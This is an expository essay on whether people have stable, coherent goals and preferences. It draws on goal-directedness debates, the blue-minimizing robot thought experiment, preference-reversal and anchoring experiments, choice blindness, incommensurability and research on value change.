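# Whether humans have stable goals, and how default behaviours shape motivation

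## What would it mean for a person to have a stable goal?

A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. People explain most of what they do by citing goals, and economists have built their discipline on a stricter version of this idea. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, described that version as the belief that agents have "stable, well-defined preferences" and choose rationally in line with them. Psychologists have since documented much behaviour that fits this version poorly, but there is also no agreement on what it means to have a goal, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

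### A woman, a novel and a phone

Suppose a woman has said for years that she wants to write a novel. She has a notebook of plot ideas and a desk, but most evenings after dinner she sits on the sofa, takes out her phone and stays there until bed.

The finished book is her goal if she has some picture of it and adjusts her behaviour to reach it, which the way she spends her evenings puts in doubt. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, shown in choice or stated in words. She says she would rather write than scroll, but at nine o'clock she scrolls. A value is a broad, lasting standard that a person uses to judge goals. If she values creativity, that value could outlast the novel and apply to painting. A drive is a recurring push, such as hunger or tiredness, that builds until something relieves it and needs no picture of a particular outcome. When she comes home tired,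 resting on the sofa relieves the tiredness.

Reaching for the phone is probably a habit, a learned response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of what the result is currently worth, so she would reach for it even when she knew there was nothing new to see. The jolt of attention when it chimes is closer to a Pavlovian response, an evolved reaction to a cue that predicts something good or bad. Default behaviour is a wider term for whatever an agent does when no goal or deliberate choice directs it, including evolved responses, habits and inaction. A default option, by contrast, is the outcome a person gets by making no choice, usually because somebody else set it. The video that starts by itself when the last one ends is a default option, and letting it run is default behaviour.

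Unlike habit, goal-directed action changes when its result loses its value or no longer depends on the action. Experimenters use both changes to tell the two apart. An outcome's controllability is how much it depends on what the agent does. A writer has a lot of control over how many pages she writes this week, but much less over whether a publisher buys the book.

### Determinacy, coherence and stability

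A person's goals can be settled in three senses. A goal is determinate when there is a fact about what would satisfy it and how it ranks against others. Preferences are coherent when they do not contradict one another at a given time. Goals or preferences are stable when they stay the same over time. The economists' phrase does not separate these senses, so evidence against one is easily mistaken for evidence against all three.

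Coherence has the simplest mathematics. Suppose the woman ranks writing above the phone, the phone above an early night, and an early night above writing, and would pay a penny for each step up. Starting from the early night, she pays to swap it for the phone, then to swap the phone for writing, then to swap writing for the early night. She is back where she began, three pence poorer. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe choices as seeking the highest expected number. No utility function fits her preferences, because the number for writing would have to be larger than itself.

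A person's preferences can also contradict each other because of wording. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people's preferences in the same decision problem can change with how it is framed. This violates the rule of invariance, which requires the same ranking of options under every description.

Each property can turn up without the other two:

- **Determinate only.** A man decides in January to run a marathon in under four hours. There is no doubt about what would count as success, and each pairwise ranking is a definite fact: training over seeing friends, friends over sleep, sleep over training. The rankings go in a circle, and by March he has dropped running for the cello.
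- **Coherent only.** A student wants, this afternoon, to "do something creative". She ranks a creative job above an office job and an office job above none, with no contradiction anywhere. But there is no fact about whether writing advertisements would count, and next month she wants to be useful instead.
- **Stable only.** For thirty years a man has wanted to be a good son, without its ever being settled what that requires. Every summer he ranks staying away above "giving up my holiday to visit her", and visiting above "letting her down for the sake of a holiday". These are the same two outcomes, ranked in opposite orders.

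The would-be novelist seems most like the son. Her wish has lasted, but there may be no fact about whether a novella would satisfy her, or whether the book matters more to her than a promotion that would take up her weekends.

### Three standards for having a goal

*Urges vs. Goals* (2012), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes Joe, who studies long hours and prides himself on his drive to make something of himself. But during those hours he doodles or looks out of the window, and he never got round to reading a link someone sent him about which degrees lead to the highest earnings. Whether Joe really cares about making something of himself depends on which standard one applies.

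The control standard is the strict one, and it matches the definition of a goal given above, on which Joe has the goal if a represented outcome controls what he does. We can test for this by changing the circumstances. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works through the possible continuations, assumes its opponent will make the best replies, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the position in a giant table and plays the move listed there. The two programs play identically under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the calculating program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to any attentive player. On Shah's account, saying that an agent has a goal means claiming that we can predict its behaviour in new situations by working out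 what would best achieve that goal.

Shah admits that this account has a gap. "Follow this exact table" should not count as a goal, but he knew of no theoretical principle that rules it out. He also thinks that many humans are goal-directed without having a goal represented in the brain that they use to choose actions. If he is right, watching what people do when their circumstances change may be more informative than looking for that representation. For the novel-writer, the change could be a free month or a broken phone. If she then writes, the book motivated her to some degree all along, whereas turning on the television would show that it motivated her very little, at least in the evenings.

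Under the pattern standard, a person has a goal if a utility function describes her choices, whatever goes on in her mind. This suits anyone who can observe purchases but not minds, but the standard is far too easy to meet. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. If a utility function assigns one point to exactly the twitches it makes and zero to anything else, the creature is a perfect maximizer. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every behaviour maximizes some function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so the fit alone does not show that a person has a goal. The reply also objects that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

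That objection is probably partly right. An animal that kept walking between two feeding places, spending energy on every trip and gaining nothing, would leave fewer offspring than one with ranked wants, so there is some reason to expect living things to fit fairly simple functions. The standard becomes a real test again if the function must be simple, concern outcomes rather than whole histories of movement, and be written down before the next choice is made. By that standard, the woman's evenings show a preference for rest and diversion, in which the novel hardly figures.

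On the endorsement standard, a goal is a commitment that a person stands behind when she thinks about it. Someone who wants to write a novel would refuse a pill that removed all wish to write, because then the book would never exist, but she would gladly take one that removed the pull of her phone. That difference is real, and it is easy to overlook under the other two standards. But people also endorse what they would like others to see them endorse, and saying that one wants to write a novel takes no effort.

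### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2011), describes a case in which the standards lead to different answers. A robot carries a camera and a laser. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the average blue value passes a threshold, the robot fires at that part of the scene and moves on. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things. Perhaps it is a surgical robot and the blue is dye on cancer cells.

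Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A blue-minimizer would destroy the projector. The robot shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and does the same on every later visit. Next, he fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the program doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The module understands holograms. It may have concluded from watching itself that its goal was to eliminate blue, and may now be ashamed that it lacks the willpower to continue.

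The robot has no goal by the control standard, because no picture of a less blue world guides its laser. Its responses to the projector and the lens both show this. Alexander agrees, calling the robot a behaviour-executor rather than a utility-maximizer. Any goal there was belonged to whoever commissioned the robot.

By the pattern standard, the goal "fewer blue objects" fits the robot's behaviour well in ordinary surroundings but fails in the projector room. Adding clauses about holograms and the current state of the lens can rescue the fit, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, where the function matches every past data point because someone adjusted it to do so.

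The plain robot endorses no goal, while the one with the side module sincerely endorses minimizing blue but cannot act on it. In the discussion beneath the post, one commenter argued that humans differ from the robot because we can ask them what they want and they can give an answer such as "I don't really know; I would defer to a smarter version of me". Another replied by describing a robot that gives this sort of thoughtful answer and then goes back to shooting blue. That reply seems right, but unlike that robot, the novel-writer has an opinion of her evenings that has at least some effect on how she spends them. For example, she can leave the phone in the kitchen.

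A further variation, by the commenter Wei Dai, shows that a goal can control behaviour even when nothing definite would count as achieving it. His robot does represent an outcome: it models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. It behaves as before, but the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what would satisfy its preference. The same may be true of a person who wants to write a novel as part of an imagined literary life that nobody leads.

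Alexander playfully considers several explanations for the robot's failure: it only pretends to care about blue to impress allies, it contains two agents with different aims, or it lacks techniques for staying focused. People explain the failures of would-be novelists in the same ways. He thinks each explanation is partly true, but that the deeper mistake was to call the robot a blue-minimizer at all.

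### Stable tastes or constructed values

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) makes the boldest case for stability. It treats tastes as constant over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. On this view, when behaviour changes or differs between people, economists must explain it by changes or differences in prices and incomes, never in tastes.

The trick is a wide notion of price. In their model people do not want goods as such. They combine goods with time and skill to produce what they are after. Someone who listens to music produces "music appreciation", and the amount depends on the hours spent and on skill built up by earlier listening. The cost of one more unit is roughly

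π = w / MP − A

where w is the hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour yields, and A is the value of the future hours that today's listening will save. With practice MP usually rises and π falls, so the listener consumes more appreciation while the taste for it stays put. Heroin works in reverse. Each dose reduces the capacity for later euphoria, so euphoria becomes dearer and the user gets less of it. If the user's demand barely responds to price, heroin use grows all the same.

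Stigler and Becker explain habit by the cost of making decisions. If a full search for the best price costs C, the good costs p, and the price at the usual shop rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, the cheapest policy is to search once every √(2C/δp) purchases. With a $2 search, a $10 item and a 1 per cent rise, that is about every sixth purchase, and between searches it is cheaper to return to the same shop without thinking.

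An economist of this school would say that the novel-writer chooses her phone over writing because her skill is low, not because she has lost interest. She has written little, so an evening at the desk yields a poor paragraph, while the phone entertains her with almost no effort. The economist would predict that if she gets through a few months of practice, writing will become easier and she will do more of it.

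It is less clear that this is a discovery about tastes. Whenever behaviour changes, a theorist can add a variable to the utility function and declare the function stable, and some of the variables here, such as a person's stock of "euphoric capital", are very hard to observe. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. The thesis still has content, because they drew testable consequences from it, for instance that a price rise should cut addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods only a little and their use of beneficially addictive ones much more. But it is a claim about patterns in behaviour, and it leaves open whether anyone represents or endorses the stable utility function.

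Tversky and Thaler (1990), in *Preference Reversals*, described three views of people's values. Values might exist as body temperature does, so that people perceive and report them with some error or bias. People might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might construct their values while being asked about them. Tversky and Thaler thought the third view best fitted the research they reviewed, on people whose ranking of two options reverses depending on how they are asked.

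Suppose a researcher asks the novel-writer how much the book matters to her. If values are like body temperature, her answer is a noisy reading, and asking many times in different ways should give a more accurate estimate. If she knows her values as she knows her multiplication tables, asking once is enough. If she constructs an answer each time she is asked, there may be no underlying value for her answers to converge on. Her answers could still be stable if the researcher always asked in the same way.

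## Do people's choices reveal settled preferences?

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments in which people's preferences changed depending on how researchers asked about them. If people know their preferences, even roughly, the method of asking should not matter much. When someone compares the weights of two parcels, the same one comes out heavier whether they put both on a balance or weigh each separately. Theories of rational choice assume that preferences work the same way, an assumption psychologists call procedure invariance.

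### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets such as this one:

- **The safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

A bet's expected value is what it would pay on average over many plays. The two are almost the same:

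safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

It is reasonable to prefer either bet. But suppose a man chooses the safe bet, and then says that he would sell the safe bet for no less than $4 and the long shot for no less than $6. His lowest selling price for a bet is the sum of money that he likes exactly as much as the bet. If ≻ means "he prefers" and ~ means "he likes equally", then

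safe bet ≻ long shot ~ $6 ≻ $4 ~ safe bet

and he prefers the safe bet to itself. No utility function can describe both his choice and his prices.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named a lowest selling price for each bet on its own. The researchers paid them for taking part, but nobody played the bets. Most of the students (127) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students rated their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when they later reversed them, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

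Careless answers do not explain this either. The two kinds of reversal would be about equally common under Lichtenstein and Slovic's model of careless answering, but 42.5 per cent of the pairs of answers were reversals in the direction they had predicted and 3.1 per cent were reversals in the other direction.

Fourteen more students then played for real money, with a roulette wheel to settle the bets. The experimenter had them make every choice and set every price three times. Before the final round, he reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. Six of them still put a higher price on the other bet every time they chose the safe one, and five did so some of the time.

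The researchers interviewed these eleven and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter showed them how their answers could be used to take their points, and two refused altogether. In a transcript of one interview, a student prices a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe bet. Lichtenstein sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 401. She now has both bets again and 149 of his points. He laughs, sees that she could go on doing this indefinitely, and considers lowering his price for the long shot. But he says he would be doing it "just to make myself look rational", because the long shot is worth more than that to him, and he still wants to play the safe bet.

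Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for everything else, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no obvious number to start from, so the odds count for more. One student tried to justify a price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter told him that his chance of winning was much less than a half, he admitted that he had looked at the odds while choosing but not while pricing.

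In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Another economist, Reilly, put the money on the desk in front of people, which made reversals somewhat less common but did not eliminate them. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the same pattern among gamblers, reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. On one pair of bets at a Las Vegas casino, 87 per cent of the players who chose the safe bet asked a higher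 price for the long shot.

A reversal can occur because a person's preferences are circular or because their prices don't match what they would choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations by adding a sum of cash between the person's two prices, such as $5 in the example above. A man with circular preferences will take the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safe bet. If he has merely overpriced the long shot, he will take $5 instead of it, despite having just valued it at $6. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular. The other 90 per cent were failures of procedure invariance, mainly caused by overpricing the long shot. So people's choices were mostly consistent with each other, but not with their prices.

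One could still defend the idea of a settled ranking by trusting choices and ignoring prices, but this is hard to justify. Slovic describes an experiment on road safety in which one programme saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between the two programmes, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice. Choosing may lead people to rely too heavily on whichever consideration is easiest to defend. A government that wanted to know how its citizens weigh lives against money would get nearly opposite answers from the two methods, and it isn't obvious which it should believe.

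Preference reversals do shrink in some markets. Slovic credits two teams with eliminating them in settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) call one of these results, by Cox and Grether, only a reduction, and note that it was achieved by replacing the individual pricing task with markets of several people. A trader who loses money whenever her choices contradict each other will learn to make them consistent, but she could do that without learning what she had wanted before.

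### Coherent arbitrariness

People's choices can also be largely consistent even when they have no settled idea of what something is worth to them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether a student would actually buy something and on what terms, and the rules gave students no reason to misstate their limit.

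Although the digits carry no information about keyboards, the fifth of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. For every product, students with digits above the median gave values 57 to 107 per cent higher than those with digits below it. Psychologists call a number that shifts later judgements towards it an anchor.

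The students' rankings were much steadier than their prices. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have a range of acceptable prices for each item. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. She could answer yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she says yes, that answer sets a precedent, and she will then value both bottles at $25 or more, with the better one higher. Her later answers would look orderly to anyone who saw only those.

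Because the students might have been guessing at market prices, Ariely and colleagues also tested something with no market price, a high-pitched scream through headphones. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and heard the sound whenever the computer's random offer exceeded their price. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They had all heard the sound before naming a price, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the gap.

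Later work has made these effects look smaller. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, observed that anchoring replicates well on classic questions of fact, but that studies of anchoring on preferences have had inconsistent results. In the meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 effect sizes, high and low anchors moved answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart on average, which is a large effect. But that average covers all sorts of judgements, including guesses about quantities.

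*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) is more relevant because it pools 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies, and financial incentives made no discernible difference. Effects were larger when the anchor was not random. People may learn something about quality from a price that somebody chose, so it can be sensible to take notice of it, and only a random anchor is a clean test of arbitrariness. The threefold gap in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how far people's valuations usually move, although the average effect is not zero.

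### Defending a choice one did not make

In most of these experiments people know what they have chosen, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues misled them about it in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed on no more than about a quarter of these trials. On the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down seconds earlier, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

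Researchers found that shoppers in a supermarket often failed to notice when the jam or tea they had chosen was switched for another. They found the same effect in politics. In a survey before the 2010 Swedish election, they secretly changed some of voters' answers to policy questions to favour the opposing side. The voters noticed fewer than a quarter of the changes and often argued for the altered positions.

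A person who misses a swap may have had a slight but real preference for one face and then forgotten which face it was, so the original choice was not necessarily arbitrary. But in the experiments, people gave much the same kinds of explanation for choices they had made and for choices they had not. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person is reporting a preference they already had. This is a problem for the endorsement standard of having a goal, which relies on what people endorse when they think about it.

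The false feedback can also change what people want. In later experiments by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people who had accepted the swapped face became more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. So defending a choice may be one way people acquire a preference.

### No master list

Slovic concluded that when options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". Their strategy depends on the task. They might start from a number and adjust it, go by the most prominent feature, or ignore what the options have in common. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who thought people are better described as solving problems than as maximizing anything. Krantz held that people have many goals with no common measure, and that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized".

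Slovic limited his claim to certain kinds of decision, but the psychologist Nick Chater extends it to all of mental life in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). Chater begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Because she is a fictional character, there is no fact beyond the text about whether she really wanted to die. Chater thinks real people are in the same position. If Anna had been real and had survived, her account of her motives would have been another interpretation, composed when somebody asked. He argues that the brain improvises beliefs and desires from moment to moment, so quickly that people think they are reporting ones they already had. Behaviour is still not random in his view, because people improvise from memories of what they have thought and done before, and these precedents give each person a recognisable character.

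On this view, there is no hidden fact about how much the book matters to the novel-writer. She has said for years that it does, and each time she says it, it becomes a little easier to say again.

Chater's evidence clearly shows that people make up explanations without realising it and that at least some valuations depend on the question, but it does not show that nothing lasting lies behind either. More than 95 per cent of the students in the first anchoring experiment agreed about which keyboard accessory was worth more, which would be surprising if each were improvising afresh. Chater could answer that any sensible improviser would see the obvious difference in quality. But a lasting disposition to respond to quality in the same way is a good part of what most people mean by a preference.

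### Preferences that shift for a decision and then fade

Psychologists have long claimed that choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate everything again. The women rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that people could rate an item higher relative to the alternative after choosing it, even if their preferences had not changed. Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a lamp the same rating, but ratings are noisy and she actually likes the toaster slightly more. She will probably choose the toaster. When she rates both again, the toaster will on average score higher because she already preferred it. The researcher has learned something about her preference from a choice that did not change it.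 Later experiments that controlled for this still found that choice changed preferences, though by less than the original design would suggest.

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as a cubicle or a long commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs, one with a private office and a short commute, the other with a higher salary and more holiday. When they rated the features again straight after choosing, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they had picked. Those who took the higher salary now valued salary more and minded the cubicle less, while the ratings of those who took the private office changed in the opposite direction. A week later, the ratings had returned to about where they had started.

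In a second experiment, with 82 students, the researchers waited only about a quarter of an hour. Two pairs of jobs gave four groups of choosers, and in three of the groups the ratings had already returned to roughly their original level. For one pair, a combined score of how far the ratings favoured one side rose from 0.84 before the choice to 1.56 just after it, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. The fourth group had picked the highest-paid job, and the researchers had no firm explanation for why its ratings did not return.

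This rise and fall is hard to explain by Chen and Risen's argument alone. If the choice had only revealed an existing preference, the ratings should have stayed apart in the later test. A passing mood may have influenced both the choice and the ratings just after it. But Simon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the shift began before people had decided, and they think its purpose is to make a close decision easier. The mind exaggerates the advantages of the option slightly ahead until it is far enough ahead to choose with confidence.

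Both sides of the debate can use this result. The ratings changed to suit the decision, as Slovic would expect, but they later returned to roughly where they started, which is hard to explain if people have no lasting preferences. The students mostly chose the job that their first ratings already favoured, so the shift amplified their preferences rather than reversing them. The evidence is weak in places, since the jobs were imaginary and the samples small, and finding no difference from the starting point among 28 people doesn't show that there was none. Simon and colleagues also expect some shifts to last, particularly when the features are new to people or when people keep going back over the decision. This may explain why false feedback has more durable effects in choice blindness experiments, where people have to argue for their supposed choice.

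### Finding out what one likes

Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. Under this hypothesis, people facing an unfamiliar task act impulsively and choose badly. With practice, feedback and incentives, their choices become stable and begin to reflect the preferences they had all along. If he is right, experiments on students who have never priced a bet before study people when their choices least reflect their preferences.

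Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher whose own experiments had helped to establish that preferences depend on context, argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that people also have inherent preferences, or dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have not yet come across. A woman who has never heard a cello may love it or be bored by it when she does, and the wording of a question about cellos will have little effect on her reaction. Experiments on context tend to study small choices between similar options, so they can overstate how much context affects people's preferences for things they use for years.

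Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position, arguing that people construct their preferences when a choice is new to them but not once they have relevant experience. A man buying his first pushchair does not know whether he wants a heavy one for stability or a light one for easy steering. A woman who has already owned a heavy one knows that she wants a light one and that weight matters most to her.

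Hoeffler and Ariely tested which kinds of experience make preferences more stable by having 84 students earn points for listening to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and reward. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between two noises and then heard the one they had picked. For some of these students the choice was trivial, because the noises differed only in how many points they earned. For the rest it involved a trade-off. All the students then made 45 choices between new noises. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced trade-offs. In later studies, the researchers found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also made preferences more stable.

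Preferences could settle with experience because people discover what they want, as Plott argues, or because they set precedents and stick to them. These explanations imply different results when people start from different arbitrary points. Discovery should bring their preferences together, or at least towards where they would have ended up without the anchor, while following precedent would make each person consistent but leave the differences between them. The experiments with the scream come close to testing this, since people heard the sound and priced it repeatedly after starting from different anchors. Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the arbitrariness. This is evidence against discovery, at least for the price of an annoying noise over 25 minutes. It is much harder to test whether the same holds for careers or friendships, because researchers cannot assign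 people a random starting point and then wait ten years.

### How consistent are ordinary choices?

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman tested consistency on a much larger scale in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), with more than a thousand Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to do so. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next.

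They scored people with an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday tea costs £1 and cake £2, and she buys two teas and four cakes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four teas and two cakes. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost only £8, so by choosing Monday's she showed that she preferred it. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would also have cost £8, so by choosing Tuesday's she showed the opposite preference.

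The index measures how bad the contradiction is. Suppose we count a basket as rejected only if she could have bought it with a fraction *e* of her budget. When *e* is 1, both baskets count as rejected, and she contradicts herself. When *e* is 0.8, we count only £8 of her budget each day, which is exactly what the other basket cost, so neither day shows a strict preference and the contradiction disappears. Her score is 0.8, the largest value of *e* at which her choices are consistent. She was in effect wasting up to a fifth of her money. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

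The Dutch adults scored about 0.88 on average, which means that cutting the budgets by around 12 per cent would have removed a typical person's contradictions. Simulated people who divide their money at random score much lower. Scores varied widely, and people with higher scores tended to be wealthier, even after accounting for income and education. The index therefore probably measures more than skill at the experiment's computer task.

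So most people are fairly consistent when they make many similar decisions in the same format. But the index measures only coherence, so a high score does not show where the preferences came from. Someone who always splits her money equally between the accounts will score a perfect 1, whether she dislikes risk or made up the rule just before the experiment. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers all her earlier choices and wants to be consistent with them can avoid ever contradicting herself, even if her first choice was arbitrary. The experiment also could not have detected a preference reversal, because all the participants made their choices in the same format throughout.

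### Settled preferences with gaps

Much of this debate assumes that a person with settled preferences can rank any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Economists call such preferences complete. Several philosophers think this standard is too demanding, even for someone who knows what she wants.

Suppose the novel-writer can either take a promotion or go part-time and write. She has thought about it carefully, and neither seems better. Her employer then adds £500 a year to the promotion. She definitely prefers the promotion with the £500 to the promotion without it, so if the two careers had been equally good to her, she would now prefer the promotion to writing. But she is as torn as before, so the careers were not equally good to her, even though neither was better.

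This is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to compare careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. He concluded that such options are incommensurable, meaning that it is not true that either is better or that they are equal. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), thinks that they can still be compared, because two options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

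One objection is that one career really is better and the woman just cannot tell. This is plausible for careers, where so much depends on how things turn out, but Chang answers with a case in which little is unknown. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither better. She may also not prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea to the coffee, though she has all the evidence she could want about how they taste to her. Other philosophers, such as John Broome, reply that "better" is vague here, as "bald" is for a man with some hair. On either view, there is no fact about how she ranks the two, so her goals are not fully determinate.

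A single utility function cannot represent a gap in her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of functions can, if she counts as preferring one option only when every function in the set scores it higher. For example, a function that gives more weight to money might score writing at 6, the promotion at 10, and the promotion with an extra £500 at 10.1. One that gives more weight to creative work might score them at 9, 5 and 5.1. Both functions score the promotion higher with the £500, but only the second scores writing above the promotion, so the set does not rank writing against either version of the promotion.

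Gaps in her preferences carry a risk. She prefers neither writing nor the promotion, even with an extra £500 a year, so she could swap the promotion with the £500 for writing, and then swap writing for the promotion without it. She would end up £500 a year worse off. Unlike the student with the bets, she doesn't want to make either swap, and she can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. But her choices will then depend on which options she has already turned down.

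Gaps of this kind would explain much of coherent arbitrariness. The woman who would pay between $5 and $30 for a bottle of wine has a settled view that $3 is cheap and $40 is too much, but none about $20, so an irrelevant number can determine whether she would pay it. Such gaps explain preference reversals less well, because the students in the first betting experiment said their preferences were fairly strong, and most never used the lowest rating, "slight".

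## How much do people's goals and values change over the years?

Most experiments on preference reversals and anchoring take an hour or two. They can show whether a person's preferences contradict each other at the time, but not whether those preferences will be the same in ten years. To measure long-term change, psychologists have to ask the same people the same questions years apart. People change a fair amount, though far from completely, and some of the apparent change comes from the questionnaires.

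### Rank and average

Suppose researchers ask four people, at age 20 and again at 40, to rate how important achievement is to them from 0 to 10. The table gives invented scores at 20 and two possible sets of scores at 40.

| | Age 20 | Age 40, first outcome | Age 40, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 |
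| Correlation with scores at 20 | | 1 | 0 |

In the first outcome, everybody cares less about achievement than before, but Ana still cares the most and Dev the least. Psychologists would call this perfect rank-order stability with mean-level change. In the second, the average has not changed, but someone's score at 20 doesn't help predict their score at 40.

Psychologists measure rank-order stability by correlating people's earlier and later scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means two people picked at random keep the same order about two times in three. At 0.7 they keep it about three times in four, and at 0 half the time. Everyone can change even when the correlation is high, for example if all their scores rise by a similar amount.

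### Basic values

Much of the research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranged them in a circle, with values that usually favour the same action next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, an employee whose boss tells her to do something she objects to can act on conformity and security by complying, or on self-direction by refusing.

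Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, questioned 811 secondary school pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries at the start and end of a school year, nine months apart. The correlations between their earlier and later scores ranged from 0.58 for security and self-direction to 0.68 for conformity. On average, the pupils came to care less about benevolence and universalism, and more about power, achievement and self-direction. When one value became more important to a pupil, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise with it and the opposite values tended to fall. Bardi and colleagues also found that people's values changed more when they had been through more life-changing events, and that age made little difference once the researchers accounted for those events.

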